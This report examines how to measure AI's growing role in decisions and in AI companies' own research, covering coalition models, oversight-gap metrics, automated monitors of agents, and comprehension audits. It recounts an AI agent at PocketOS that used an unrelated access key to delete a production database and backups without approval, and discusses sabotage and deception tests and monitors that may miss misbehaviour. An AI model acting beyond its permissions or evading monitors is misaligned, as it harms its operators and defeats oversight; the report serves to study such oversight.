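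There is also good evidence that AI can settle a decision while the person responsible believes they made it. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 professional analysts a dataset and an AI coding agent, and asked them to recommend whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. The work involved four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts didn't know this.

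Those four decisions produced the 86% figure that Pistillo and colleagues cite for how often people followed their agent. Without any influence from the agent, the coin flip would have produced 50%. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. More than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the agent was Claude Code, so the company was reporting an unflattering result about people's use of its own product.

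This is a problem for override rates, because analysts who reject 14% of an agent's suggestions look as though they are exercising judgement. Planting errors for reviewers to find wouldn't have revealed the influence either, since neither option was an error. The random assignment did reveal it, and an organisation could use the same method on a shortlist. It could occasionally restore a randomly chosen option that the AI had excluded, and record how often the committee picked it. If the committee regularly did so, the AI's filtering would be changing decisions. In his own work, Boudreaux takes the simpler precaution of setting out his ideas before he asks the model anything.

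### The formal end state

Moon and Boudreaux identify an end point for the loss of agency, at which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. People outside it can't settle anything, even together. The economist Amartya Sen argued that everyone should be able to decide some personal matters alone, such as which side to sleep on. In the end state, the coalition makes even those choices. Social choice theorists use the term "oligarchy" for a closely related arrangement, in which the members can settle anything if they agree and each of them has a veto.

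Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how far away this end state is. But the end state is defined by how concentrated power is, regardless of whether people or AI systems hold it. Five people who decide everything unanimously already meet the definition, because their only minimal coalition is all five of them, even though each of them has a veto. If five different AI systems decide by majority and no human has a vote, the definition isn't met, because there are 10 minimal coalitions. The distance to the end state is therefore useful only together with information about who is in the coalitions.

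The result also depends on how one counts AI systems. If the AI members of the city's committee are copies of one model and always vote alike, it makes more sense to treat them as a single member with several votes. The committee then reaches the end state as soon as the copies hold three seats, because the model can decide every vote regardless of how the other members vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar effect on accuracy, where a group whose members all follow a few opinion leaders is no more reliable than those leaders alone.

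Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse the process. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. The first reason follows fairly directly from the model, because a coalition that is decisive for every choice also decides who gets to decide, so nobody else can change the rules without its consent. Lost skills and high costs, however, could prevent a return much earlier, while people still had most of the votes. An organisation that tracked only its distance from the end state could miss this earlier loss of reversibility.

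### Institutions without clear rules

The model is easiest to apply where everyone knows the decision rule, which is rare. *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes a system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that produces risk scores for child welfare screening. Suppose that in a similar system, a caseworker and a supervisor together decide whether to investigate a family. On paper, they are the only minimal coalition. But if they nearly always follow the score, the software heavily influences the decision, as do the people who chose its data and set the cutoff. Santoro argues that the human reviewer often becomes involved only after others have fixed the system's objectives and constraints. The model can't settle whether the software's designers belong to the coalition, so an analyst would have to decide.

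AI can also have power that nobody intended to give it. *When the Machine Decides* (2026), a commentary in The Washington Stand, describes an AI assistant that ran into a login error at the company PocketOS. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database and backups in nine seconds, without asking for approval. The company eventually recovered the data. A list of who could decide what at PocketOS would probably not have included this power. For software agents, an audit of coalitions would have to cover access rights as well as official roles.

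*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) raises a more general doubt about counting who takes part in decisions. It argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. For example, a city could let AI time its traffic lights while residents decided how to balance short journeys against quiet streets. People would then be in the minimal coalition for the choice that mattered most to them, but not in those for thousands of smaller ones. As with the delegation share, the result depends on which decisions the analyst includes and how they weight them. The argument holds only as long as people can tell whether the AI is following their priorities and can replace it if it isn't.

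### Minimum human participation

For high-stakes fields such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions. According to RAND's summary of the report, these minimums should reflect what each field needs for legitimacy and reversibility, and bodies such as NIST, the US standards agency, could add coalition composition to the AI risks they measure. (The Washington Stand commentary claims that RAND wants NIST to set enforceable minimums, which is stronger than RAND's own wording.) The model provides indicators and a reason to have thresholds, but the summary doesn't specify levels or say what should happen when a decision-making body falls below its minimum.

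Requiring human presence can also give less protection than it seems to. Suppose the city's committee has three AI members and two people, and the city rules that no decision is valid without at least one person's vote. The AI members can no longer decide alone, but they need to persuade only one of the two people. If the city requires both people's votes, each person has a veto. Under either rule, the two people still can't approve a project that all the AI members oppose.

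Whether a human veto is enough depends on what happens without a decision. A veto may be enough for a military strike, because the strike doesn't go ahead unless someone approves it. But a veto over new payments doesn't help someone whose benefit claim an AI system has refused. They need a person with the power to grant it. To keep the power to approve in human hands on a five-member committee, the city could limit AI to two seats or let the human members overrule the AI members.

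A five-member committee could stop three AI members from deciding alone by requiring four votes, with no special rule for AI. However, if the committee had three people and two AI members, the people could no longer decide alone either. A rule that favours human members avoids this but treats voters unequally. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method for choosing between two options that satisfies four basic conditions, one of which is that every vote counts the same. A human minimum breaks that condition by design, so a city that gave AI systems a vote would have to say openly that their votes counted for less.

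Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations and governments to track the composition of decisive coalitions over time, because no single change looks catastrophic. In the city's case, a yearly record would show that the people who must agree went from three of five to three of four, and then to three of three. The city would then have two warnings before the replacement that makes people lose their majority.

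### Testing whether people could take decisions back

People may have enough votes to take a decision back from AI but no longer know how to make it. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping expertise, institutional knowledge and the means to deliberate.

The insurer whose AI settles 9,500 small claims a year could check this with a drill, switching the system off for a week and giving the roughly 180 new claims to its staff. If only two employees know how to assess these claims, and each can handle 40 a week, the backlog will grow by about 100 claims a week. The insurer would then know that it needs five trained people to take the work back, and it could make that number a threshold. A week is probably too short to reveal everything, since staff can put off difficult cases until the AI is back.

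The skills may also have a tipping point. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models how human capability and delegation affect each other. It assumes that learning requires both practice and some existing capability, and that people forget what they don't use. In the model, people who delegate a task get worse at it, and the worse they get, the harder it is to relearn, so past some point the loss can become irreversible. Calibrated to education, medicine, navigation and aviation, the model has a critical threshold of about 0.85 on its own scale. This threshold is more specific than anything in RAND's summary, but it depends on the model's assumptions and calibration. An insurer would still need drills to find out how close its staff were to losing the skill.

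In June 2026, Boudreaux said RAND was developing "agency audits", which governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. He compares them to existing assessments of whether a model could contribute to cyberattacks or increase biological risks. But an agency audit would depend more on how people use the model. One city might use a new model to check the arithmetic in its committee's papers, while another might use the same model to choose which hospital sites its committee sees. An audit of the model alone would produce the same result for both cities, so each would need an audit of its own decision-making, and another whenever it gave the model a new task.

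## Measures of AI's role in AI companies' own research

Some AI companies have begun to publish how much of their own research and development (R&D) is done by AI. This work includes choosing ideas, designing and running experiments, writing code and interpreting results. Bad delegation can harm an AI company's customers, as it can an insurer's, but an unnoticed mistake can also end up in the AI company's next model, which may then take over more of the work.

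In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for tracking AI's role in AI companies' own research. Most of the data they found came from benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. A high score shows that a model could probably do a task, but not whether a company lets it do the task or whether anyone checks the result.

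### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the R&D process and exercising informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI's output for errors. The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets:

$$\text{oversight gap} = \text{oversight demand} - \text{oversight achieved}$$

They distinguish both quantities from oversight capacity, meaning the expertise, staff time and monitoring tools a company could use. A company may have plenty of capacity and still skip checks to save money or time.

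Automation can narrow or widen the gap. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time for checking, and AI agents leave detailed logs. People can also monitor agents continuously, which human colleagues wouldn't accept. But AI produces more output to check, and its mistakes may be harder to spot. A company that needs fewer researchers also has fewer people to check the work, and those who remain may no longer know the code well enough to find an error.

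Suppose a lab has 20 reviewers who can each carefully read 50 code changes a week, or 1,000 in total. If staff make 800 changes a week, the reviewers can read them all. If AI raises the number to 3,000, there is a gap of 2,000 changes a week. But if the AI is reliable enough that only a third of the changes need a human reader, the reviewers can read all of those and there is no gap.

The lab's safety team and its product team would probably disagree about that third. People make different trade-offs between safety and speed, so Chan and colleagues track changes in oversight demand rather than its absolute level. Such a measure can show the gap growing but not when it has become too large, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a threshold.

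### The 14 metrics

Chan and colleagues rate how feasible each metric is and how sensitive the information would be. (Compute means computing power.)

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI's scores on tests of R&D tasks | High | Low |
| 2. Trials comparing AI, people, and both together | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 3. Tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage by AI | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
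| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as deception | High | Low to moderate |
| 5. Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| 6. Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 9. Defects in AI's output, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
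| 10. Real incidents of AI subverting the work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| 12. How the company divides its compute | Moderate to high | High |
| 13. Compute as a share of R&D spending | High | Moderate |
| 14. Lists of what AI may do | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The metrics rated most feasible cover test scores, staff opinions and spending, none of which directly measures delegation. The survey of high-stakes decisions comes closest to measuring a delegation share, but it is one of the harder metrics to collect and, along with the division of compute, one of the two most sensitive.

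Spending is easy to measure but may not help much in judging how much research AI has taken over. A company that spends 8 billion euros on compute for R&D and 2 billion on everything else has a compute share of 80%. If it spends another 10 billion on a larger training run, the share rises to 90%, even though AI has not taken over any more work. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and recommend reading the metrics together.

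### Asking how AI took part in a decision

Metric 7 is a survey about decisions such as launching or scaling up a training run, dividing compute between teams, and deploying a model. For each decision, or each type of decision, researchers would tick whichever of these statements apply:

- AI produced the initial options, and people chose from them.
- AI supplied analysis that informed the decision.
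- AI drafted the memos or other documents.
- People adopted AI's recommendation without significant changes.
- AI pointed out a risk or concern that changed the decision.

They would also rate how crucial AI's involvement was and describe any oversight of it. A company could add these questions to the forms staff already use to sign off major decisions.

A tick beside the statement about initial options would suggest that AI may be controlling the agenda, and a tick beside the one about unchanged recommendations would suggest that people may be rubber-stamping its advice. A tick beside the statement about risks is harder to interpret, because an AI that talks people out of a dangerous training run has improved their oversight.

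The delegation share calculated from these answers depends on which kind of AI involvement counts as delegation. Suppose a company makes 40 high-stakes decisions in a year. AI supplied analysis for 30 of them and drew up the options for 12, and people adopted its recommendation unchanged in 6. AI's share is then 75%, 30% or 15%, respectively. With so few decisions, just two more recommendations adopted unchanged would raise the last figure from 15% to 20%.

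Chan and colleagues rate the survey's feasibility as low to moderate, because a company would first have to define which decisions are high-stakes and how to assess AI's part in them. They still list it, along with time tracking and permission lists, among the most feasible ways for a company to start tracking oversight. Counting defects or incidents takes more effort.

They also warn that the answers would be subjective, and that researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. Even honest answers could be wrong, since many of the analysts in the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues didn't seem to notice their agent's influence and so couldn't have reported it. A low score on this survey would therefore be weak evidence that people were in charge, though a high score would be hard to dismiss.

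Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect this information confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry, because the answers could expose a company's strategy. But industry totals could hide the company that most needs attention. For example, an average of 20% across five companies could mean one company at 100% and four at zero.

### Listing what AI may do

Metric 14 lists the actions that AI systems may take and how much human review, if any, each one needs. The actions could include changing the code that runs live systems, starting training runs, deploying models, and accessing sensitive data. The company would record the default rule for each action and any notable exceptions.

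Companies that use AI agents have to make these choices anyway, so the extra work is mostly writing them down. A detailed list could reveal security weaknesses, but a summary such as "AI can't change live code on its own" would reveal less. Comparing companies is harder, because entries have to be specific enough to be informative but general enough to apply across companies.

A permission list describes policy, which may differ from practice if staff grant exceptions freely or approve requests without checking them. A list would also have missed the stray access key that the agent at PocketOS used. Conversely, a permission may look alarming but need little oversight if AI is much more reliable than people at that task.

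Even so, the list is better suited to a tripwire than most of the other metrics. Chan and colleagues concede that many of their metrics are lagging, whereas somebody has to change a permission, normally before an agent uses it. For instance, a company could promise to hold a board vote before giving AI permission to start large training runs. But this tripwire would cover only one action, and the company could grant a hundred smaller permissions without triggering it. To limit the total, it would have to decide how much each permission counts, which brings back the problem of weighting.

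### Reading two metrics together

Some metrics are more informative in combination. Chan and colleagues give the example of a rise in AI's use for high-stakes decisions together with a rise in defects in its output. Either change alone may be acceptable, since the AI may have become good enough to justify the greater use, and the defects may be confined to unimportant work. If both rise at once, the company may be trusting AI with more serious decisions while its work is getting worse.

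To count defects, a company would take random samples of AI's output, such as code changes and analyses of experiments. For each item, it would record how people had reviewed it, what was wrong with it, how serious the defect was, and when someone discovered it. But careless reviewers find fewer defects. Suppose AI's output contains 100 defects a month and reviewers find 80. A year later it contains 200 a month, but overworked reviewers find only 60. Recorded defects have fallen by a quarter, while missed defects have risen from 20 to 140.

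A combined alarm would not have gone off at this company. Some of the missed defects would probably surface later, which is why Chan and colleagues also want to record how long each one took to find. But that warning could come months late. Metric 3 could give an earlier warning. The company would instruct an AI to sabotage experiments in a sealed-off copy of the company's systems, and count how often its oversight caught the attempt. This resembles planting errors for human reviewers and has a similar weakness, because an AI acting on instructions may behave differently from one that misbehaves unprompted.

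### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. The first measure, a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, is close to a delegation share for research.

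Anthropic built the index from internal records of its work, including messages on the workplace chat service Slack, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Its own AI models then rated R&D tasks on a scale that Denain, Kwon and Ho (2026) developed at the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale has six automation levels, from AL0 to AL5. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, gives the main definitions and the results for August 2026, from which the shares in this table follow:

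| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Works fully autonomously, with no human in the loop | None in any measured area |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of the work under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Ranges from nothing (AL0) to less than at AL3 | Under 10% |

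In February 2026, Claude led less than 1% of the work. A board that checked the index every six months would have seen that share rise from almost zero at one meeting to more than a quarter at the next.

When Claude "leads" a task, a person still corrects its course and approves the output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that this definition doesn't require that person to understand the work. A task could therefore count as AL4 whether the person supervises it carefully or rubber-stamps it.

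The boundary between AL3 and AL4 also makes the change look more abrupt than it may have been. Suppose a company has 100 tasks, of which 90 are at AL3 and 10 at AL2, and a better model moves 26 of them from AL3 to AL4. The share that AI leads jumps from zero to 26%, but the average level rises only from 2.9 to 3.16. (The average has its own problem, because it treats every step on the scale as equally large.)

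The figure also depends on how tasks are weighted. If fixing a bug and designing a training run each count as one task, the 26% could consist entirely of bug fixes. Weighting tasks by how long a person would need to do them could produce a very different figure.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's own work carries a risk. A model might give AI too much credit, or miss what people contributed in conversations that aren't on Slack. If the same model rated both months by the same standard, such errors would partly cancel out, and the rise would be more trustworthy than the 26% figure. Anthropic could check this by asking people to rate a random sample of tasks without telling them the month. It plans to give independent evaluators inside access to monitor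 metrics like these.

According to its figures, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. In a month with more than a billion agent decisions, it blocked about one in 47,000. Another automated system examined the agents' transcripts afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reached a person.

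Business Today reports that this system flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week in total. At that rate, a human reviewer saw one in every one or two million transcripts through this system, although the staff who direct the agents also see some of their work. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. Deliberate sabotage tests would help distinguish between these explanations.

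Anthropic's compute figures correspond to metric 12. In one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the compute for all AI R&D and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven R&D. This is mild evidence against the fear that AI speeds up everything except safety, but it covers only one week. As Raj notes, Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time while needing less compute than training a leading model.

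### Shares of code

A simpler measure, and the most widely quoted, is the share of a company's new code that AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. AI generated 50% of new code at Google, according to an Alphabet earnings call that Chan and colleagues cite. By October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all reporting 75% or more, according to Bodkin and colleagues.

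These shares are a poor measure of how much work people have handed over. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If AI wrote 80% of that code, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers would be writing less code than in 2024 only if AI's share were above 87.5%. Much of the increase may therefore be code that nobody would otherwise have written. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one type of error, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years.

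Lines of code are also a poor measure of value, as Anthropic acknowledges. It says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Authorship also doesn't show who checked the code, and at Anthropic, AI now does part of the checking as well as most of the writing. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they can be merged. In a retrospective test, the company found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website.

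### How often people step in

Counting human interventions comes closer to measuring who directs the research. OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, includes how often its agents succeeded and how often people had to intervene, broken down by how long a task was likely to take, according to Bodkin and colleagues. For tasks of four to eight hours, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful cases, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

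Anthropic's nearest equivalent is much more favorable to the AI. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. However, Anthropic counts a session as a success only if another Claude model judges that Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections, whereas OpenAI's successes include tasks in which people intervened.

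Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It completes 40 alone and 45 after a person steps in, and it fails 15. Its success rate is 40% by Anthropic's definition and 85% by OpenAI's, with people intervening in 53% of the successes under OpenAI's definition. Both rates would be accurate, but a regulator who applied one threshold to both would be comparing different things.

Bodkin and colleagues note that intervention rates also don't measure how well people understand the work. If one researcher reads the agent's code and notices a false assumption, and another sees that the program has crashed and tells the agent to try again, both count as interventions. A falling intervention rate is as ambiguous as a falling override rate.

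### Doing the work and choosing the agenda

Code shares and intervention rates don't measure who chooses the research agenda. Anthropic says its engineers still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In one experiment, it asked a team of Claude agents whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in roughly a week. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents designed every experiment, so a measure of work done would credit AI with nearly the whole project, even though people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers.

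Carrying out research and setting its direction overlap in practice, because much of research consists of small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done instead. Its best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when the human choice could have been better, and another Claude model judged the answers, so this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general. But if the trend continues, researchers will have good reasons to let Claude choose the next step. Hundreds of such choices could determine a project's direction without anyone deciding to delegate it.

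People could also keep control of the agenda while fewer of them have a say in it. Anthropic expects each researcher to steer far more work than before. Chan and colleagues worry that if companies need radically fewer researchers, a handful of people could end up making the decisions to develop dangerous capabilities. Moon and Boudreaux call this human disenfranchisement. Tracking the number of researchers would help detect it, but possibly too late. Chan and colleagues expect people to become more valuable just before full automation, so headcount could stay high or rise until AI can do the last tasks that still need people.

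One of those last tasks may be setting the direction of research. AI could do almost everything else while people's decisions about what to work on still limited the pace of progress. If AI then took over those decisions, progress could speed up dramatically, but a metric that counts tasks might barely change, because it would record only one more automated task. A survey of high-stakes decisions would be more likely to detect this change, and a company could use one alongside an index of tasks.

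### What level would trigger a limit

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues observed that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed values of their metrics that would trigger limits. That still appeared to be true in early November. By then, new evidence about Anthropic had come out from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which had examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

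METR also concluded that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI working alone couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. So AI may have helped double the pace of research while it led only about a quarter of the work and people still approved its output. A review set to begin once AI led half the work would not have started. Anthropic's safety policy does contain a threshold for the pace of progress, but that is a different measure from the share of work AI leads.

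The assessment also shows how hard it is for outsiders to check such measures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a defence of the redactions by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

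Outsiders can't easily make up for this by testing the models that companies release. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace of improvement hadn't changed, apart from one jump. He thinks that argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A regulator that relied on public tests might therefore learn of an acceleration only after a company had been using the faster-improving models for some time.

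Setting a level may be difficult for a more basic reason. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI R&D as a serious or primary risk, but the researchers doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One objected that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the underlying danger.

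If a company promised to keep the share of its research that AI leads below 30% on the R&D Automation Index, it could meet that limit by splitting large tasks into small ones and having staff direct each piece closely. The work would then count as AL3 rather than as AI-led, even if the staff approved whatever Claude suggested. Bodkin and colleagues would instead ask the people responsible to explain the work without help from AI, and stop its development if they couldn't.

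## Audits that stop work when people cannot explain it

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, an oral examination of the responsible staff. They base the trigger on human understanding instead of AI's share of the work because nobody can say what value of an automation metric would be too high. The company could continue even if AI wrote an entire training program, as long as the responsible staff could explain it. If they couldn't, any release that depended on the program would have to wait until they could, even if AI had written only a tenth of it.

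### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had already argued that a person overseeing an AI needs a minimum understanding of the task it does, which depends on the person's role. They call this minimum the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. The person must be able to find errors in plausible output, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop or call in someone else. Being good at one of these doesn't make up for lacking another. For example, a doctor wouldn't have to make every diagnosis without AI, but would have to be able to work out the alternatives if the AI's suggestion contradicted the patient's chart.

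Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse abruptly. On ordinary days, AI makes up for whatever its users have forgotten, so their work looks fine. When something unusual happens, the users have to work out which assumption failed, and nobody notices until then that they can't. This is plausible, but Lin and colleagues haven't measured it, and they don't say how much understanding is enough. If oversight weakens gradually instead, a pass mark could still be useful, but somebody would have to choose it by deciding how much risk to accept.

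Experimental evidence suggests that AI can keep people from acquiring this understanding. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to do two short tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once, which was new to all of them. The assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

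The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. A gap that large is unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The scores differed most on questions about finding errors, a skill that anyone checking AI-written code needs. Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors (a median of three, against one) and had to fix them alone.

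How people used the assistant also seems to have mattered. Four participants who had it write all the code and pasted in the result averaged 39%. Two others who had it write the code but then asked it questions to check their understanding averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the high scorers may just have been more curious. Still, a measure of AI's share of the code would have rated both groups about the same, which is a good reason to test understanding directly. *Position* doesn't test this, but *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025), a study of note-taking, similarly reports that students understood least when AI automated the task, although they found that version the easiest to use, and that they did better with partial help.

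The Trio experiment took about an hour and involved people learning something new. It can't show whether experienced researchers lose what they already know, or how quickly.

### From selection to grade

Bodkin and colleagues would audit one "contribution" at a time, such as an experiment and its conclusions, a new dataset, or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it, including the parts that AI did.

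The auditors need to be experts in the field, and they learn the company's systems before they start. They then follow the company's research and choose contributions to examine, up to a fixed budget. They pick some at random and others because the work is important or because there are warning signs, such as a team whose output has tripled while its review comments have dwindled. They prepare without telling the team. The auditors can drop an audit, and write down why, if the records already show that people were closely involved or if the risk is low. They can't drop audits of contributions chosen at random.

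The team learns about the audit only shortly before the meeting, so that members don't have time to study work they never understood. For perhaps 90 minutes, the auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail, and follow up on the answers. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. Members must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work, because the auditors want to know what they understood when they approved it.

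The required depth depends on the subject:

| Required understanding | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, and how the team reached its decisions |
| Good familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | What happens inside the AI model and the root causes of its behaviour |

The team passes if, for each important question, at least one member can give an adequate answer. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if the gap is in a less critical part or arose because a colleague left. It fails if it has even one critical gap.

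Two fictional cases, which an AI model drafted and the authors edited, illustrate the boundary. In one, a team has built a program that tests many variants of a model and automatically passes the best one on to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code, and colleagues reviewed every change. The team lead explains the design well. An auditor then asks what happens if a test run stops early, and the lead answers that the program excludes it. When the auditor asks to see this in the code, a colleague finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished variant could therefore have beaten the finished ones, and nobody in the room knows whether one has, so the team fails the audit.

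In the other case, an engineer sees an unexplained six-point swing in a test result, reruns the test and reports only the second result. The engineer has poor reasons for ignoring the first run, but knows what happened and can list the likely causes. This team passes, with advice to be more rigorous. A team that understands its work can therefore pass even if the work is wrong.

### After a failure

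When a team fails an audit, the company must pause all releases, including internal ones, of every system that depends on the contribution the team could not explain. An executive is responsible for fixing the problem by a deadline, and the pause ends once the auditors verify the fix. After repeated failures, or a failure in a critical system, the company must suspend the team's permission to release anything, withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. The company does not discipline individuals, because the threat of discipline would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

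The team can appeal to a review board, which might be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight group. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so the team gains little by studying after the meeting. The work stays paused during the appeal, and it is also paused if the meeting doesn't take place in time. The team therefore can't keep the work going by delaying, as it could if delegation continued until somebody objected.

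This makes comprehension audits a tripwire for single contributions. The proposal doesn't specify how many failures count as repeated, or what failure rate across a company would show that it had delegated too much to AI. Bodkin and colleagues leave those details to each company's safety framework. The company's own research managers would enforce the pauses, although the auditors would check that they did.

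### How many audits are enough

A company can't examine everything, so the auditors have to infer how common failures are from a sample. If a fraction $f$ of all contributions would fail, a random one passes with probability $1-f$, and $n$ of them all pass with probability $(1-f)^n$. To have a probability $p$ of finding at least one failure, the auditors therefore need:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

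If 25% of contributions would fail an audit, the formula gives 17 audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues consider this a modest number for three months. The same chance requires 44 audits at a failure rate of 10% and 90 at 5%.

Seventeen audits would detect a serious loss of understanding but could easily miss the beginning of one. At a 5% failure rate, they have a 58% chance of finding even one failure. If all 17 teams pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 16% (at 95% confidence). Auditors would therefore look for warning signs as well as selecting teams at random.

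The calculation assumes that the results are independent and that auditors recognise every failure. If auditors saved time by examining several contributions from the same team, the results would tend to agree, and 17 audits would provide less information than 17 independent ones. If auditors noticed only 70% of failures, they would need 24 audits instead of 17.

### Review in open-source projects

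One warning sign is that people review code less closely. Bodkin and colleagues looked for this in 2,135 public AI projects on GitHub, from 224 organisations. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. The projects accepted between 54,000 and 162,000 proposed changes in each quarter. The researchers identified AI's involvement by the traces that AI tools leave, such as labels on code or the names of automated accounts, and found them in 17% of the changes proposed in the last quarter. The true share is probably higher, because many tools leave no trace.

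Among 337 regular contributors, the median number of lines of code submitted per quarter nearly tripled, from about 6,300 to 17,700, but reviewers' comments did not grow in proportion. The table covers changes reviewed by at least one person other than the author, and leaves out accounts that submit changes in bulk. The last two rows are calculated from the study's monthly figures.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
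|---|---|---|---|
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per line fell by more than half, but comments per change fell by only about a quarter, because the changes had grown. The study counted all files, including automatically generated ones that reviewers often skip for good reason. If most of the extra lines are in such files, the fall per line exaggerates the decline in reviewers' attention, but if they are ordinary code, reviewers are commenting on much less of it.

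The fall was nearly as steep for changes without detected AI, perhaps because AI helped to write many of those too, or because reviewing declined for other reasons. The share of these changes that received any human review held steady at about 80%. It was typically 8 points lower for changes with detected AI, but this gap disappears if larger teams count for more in the average.

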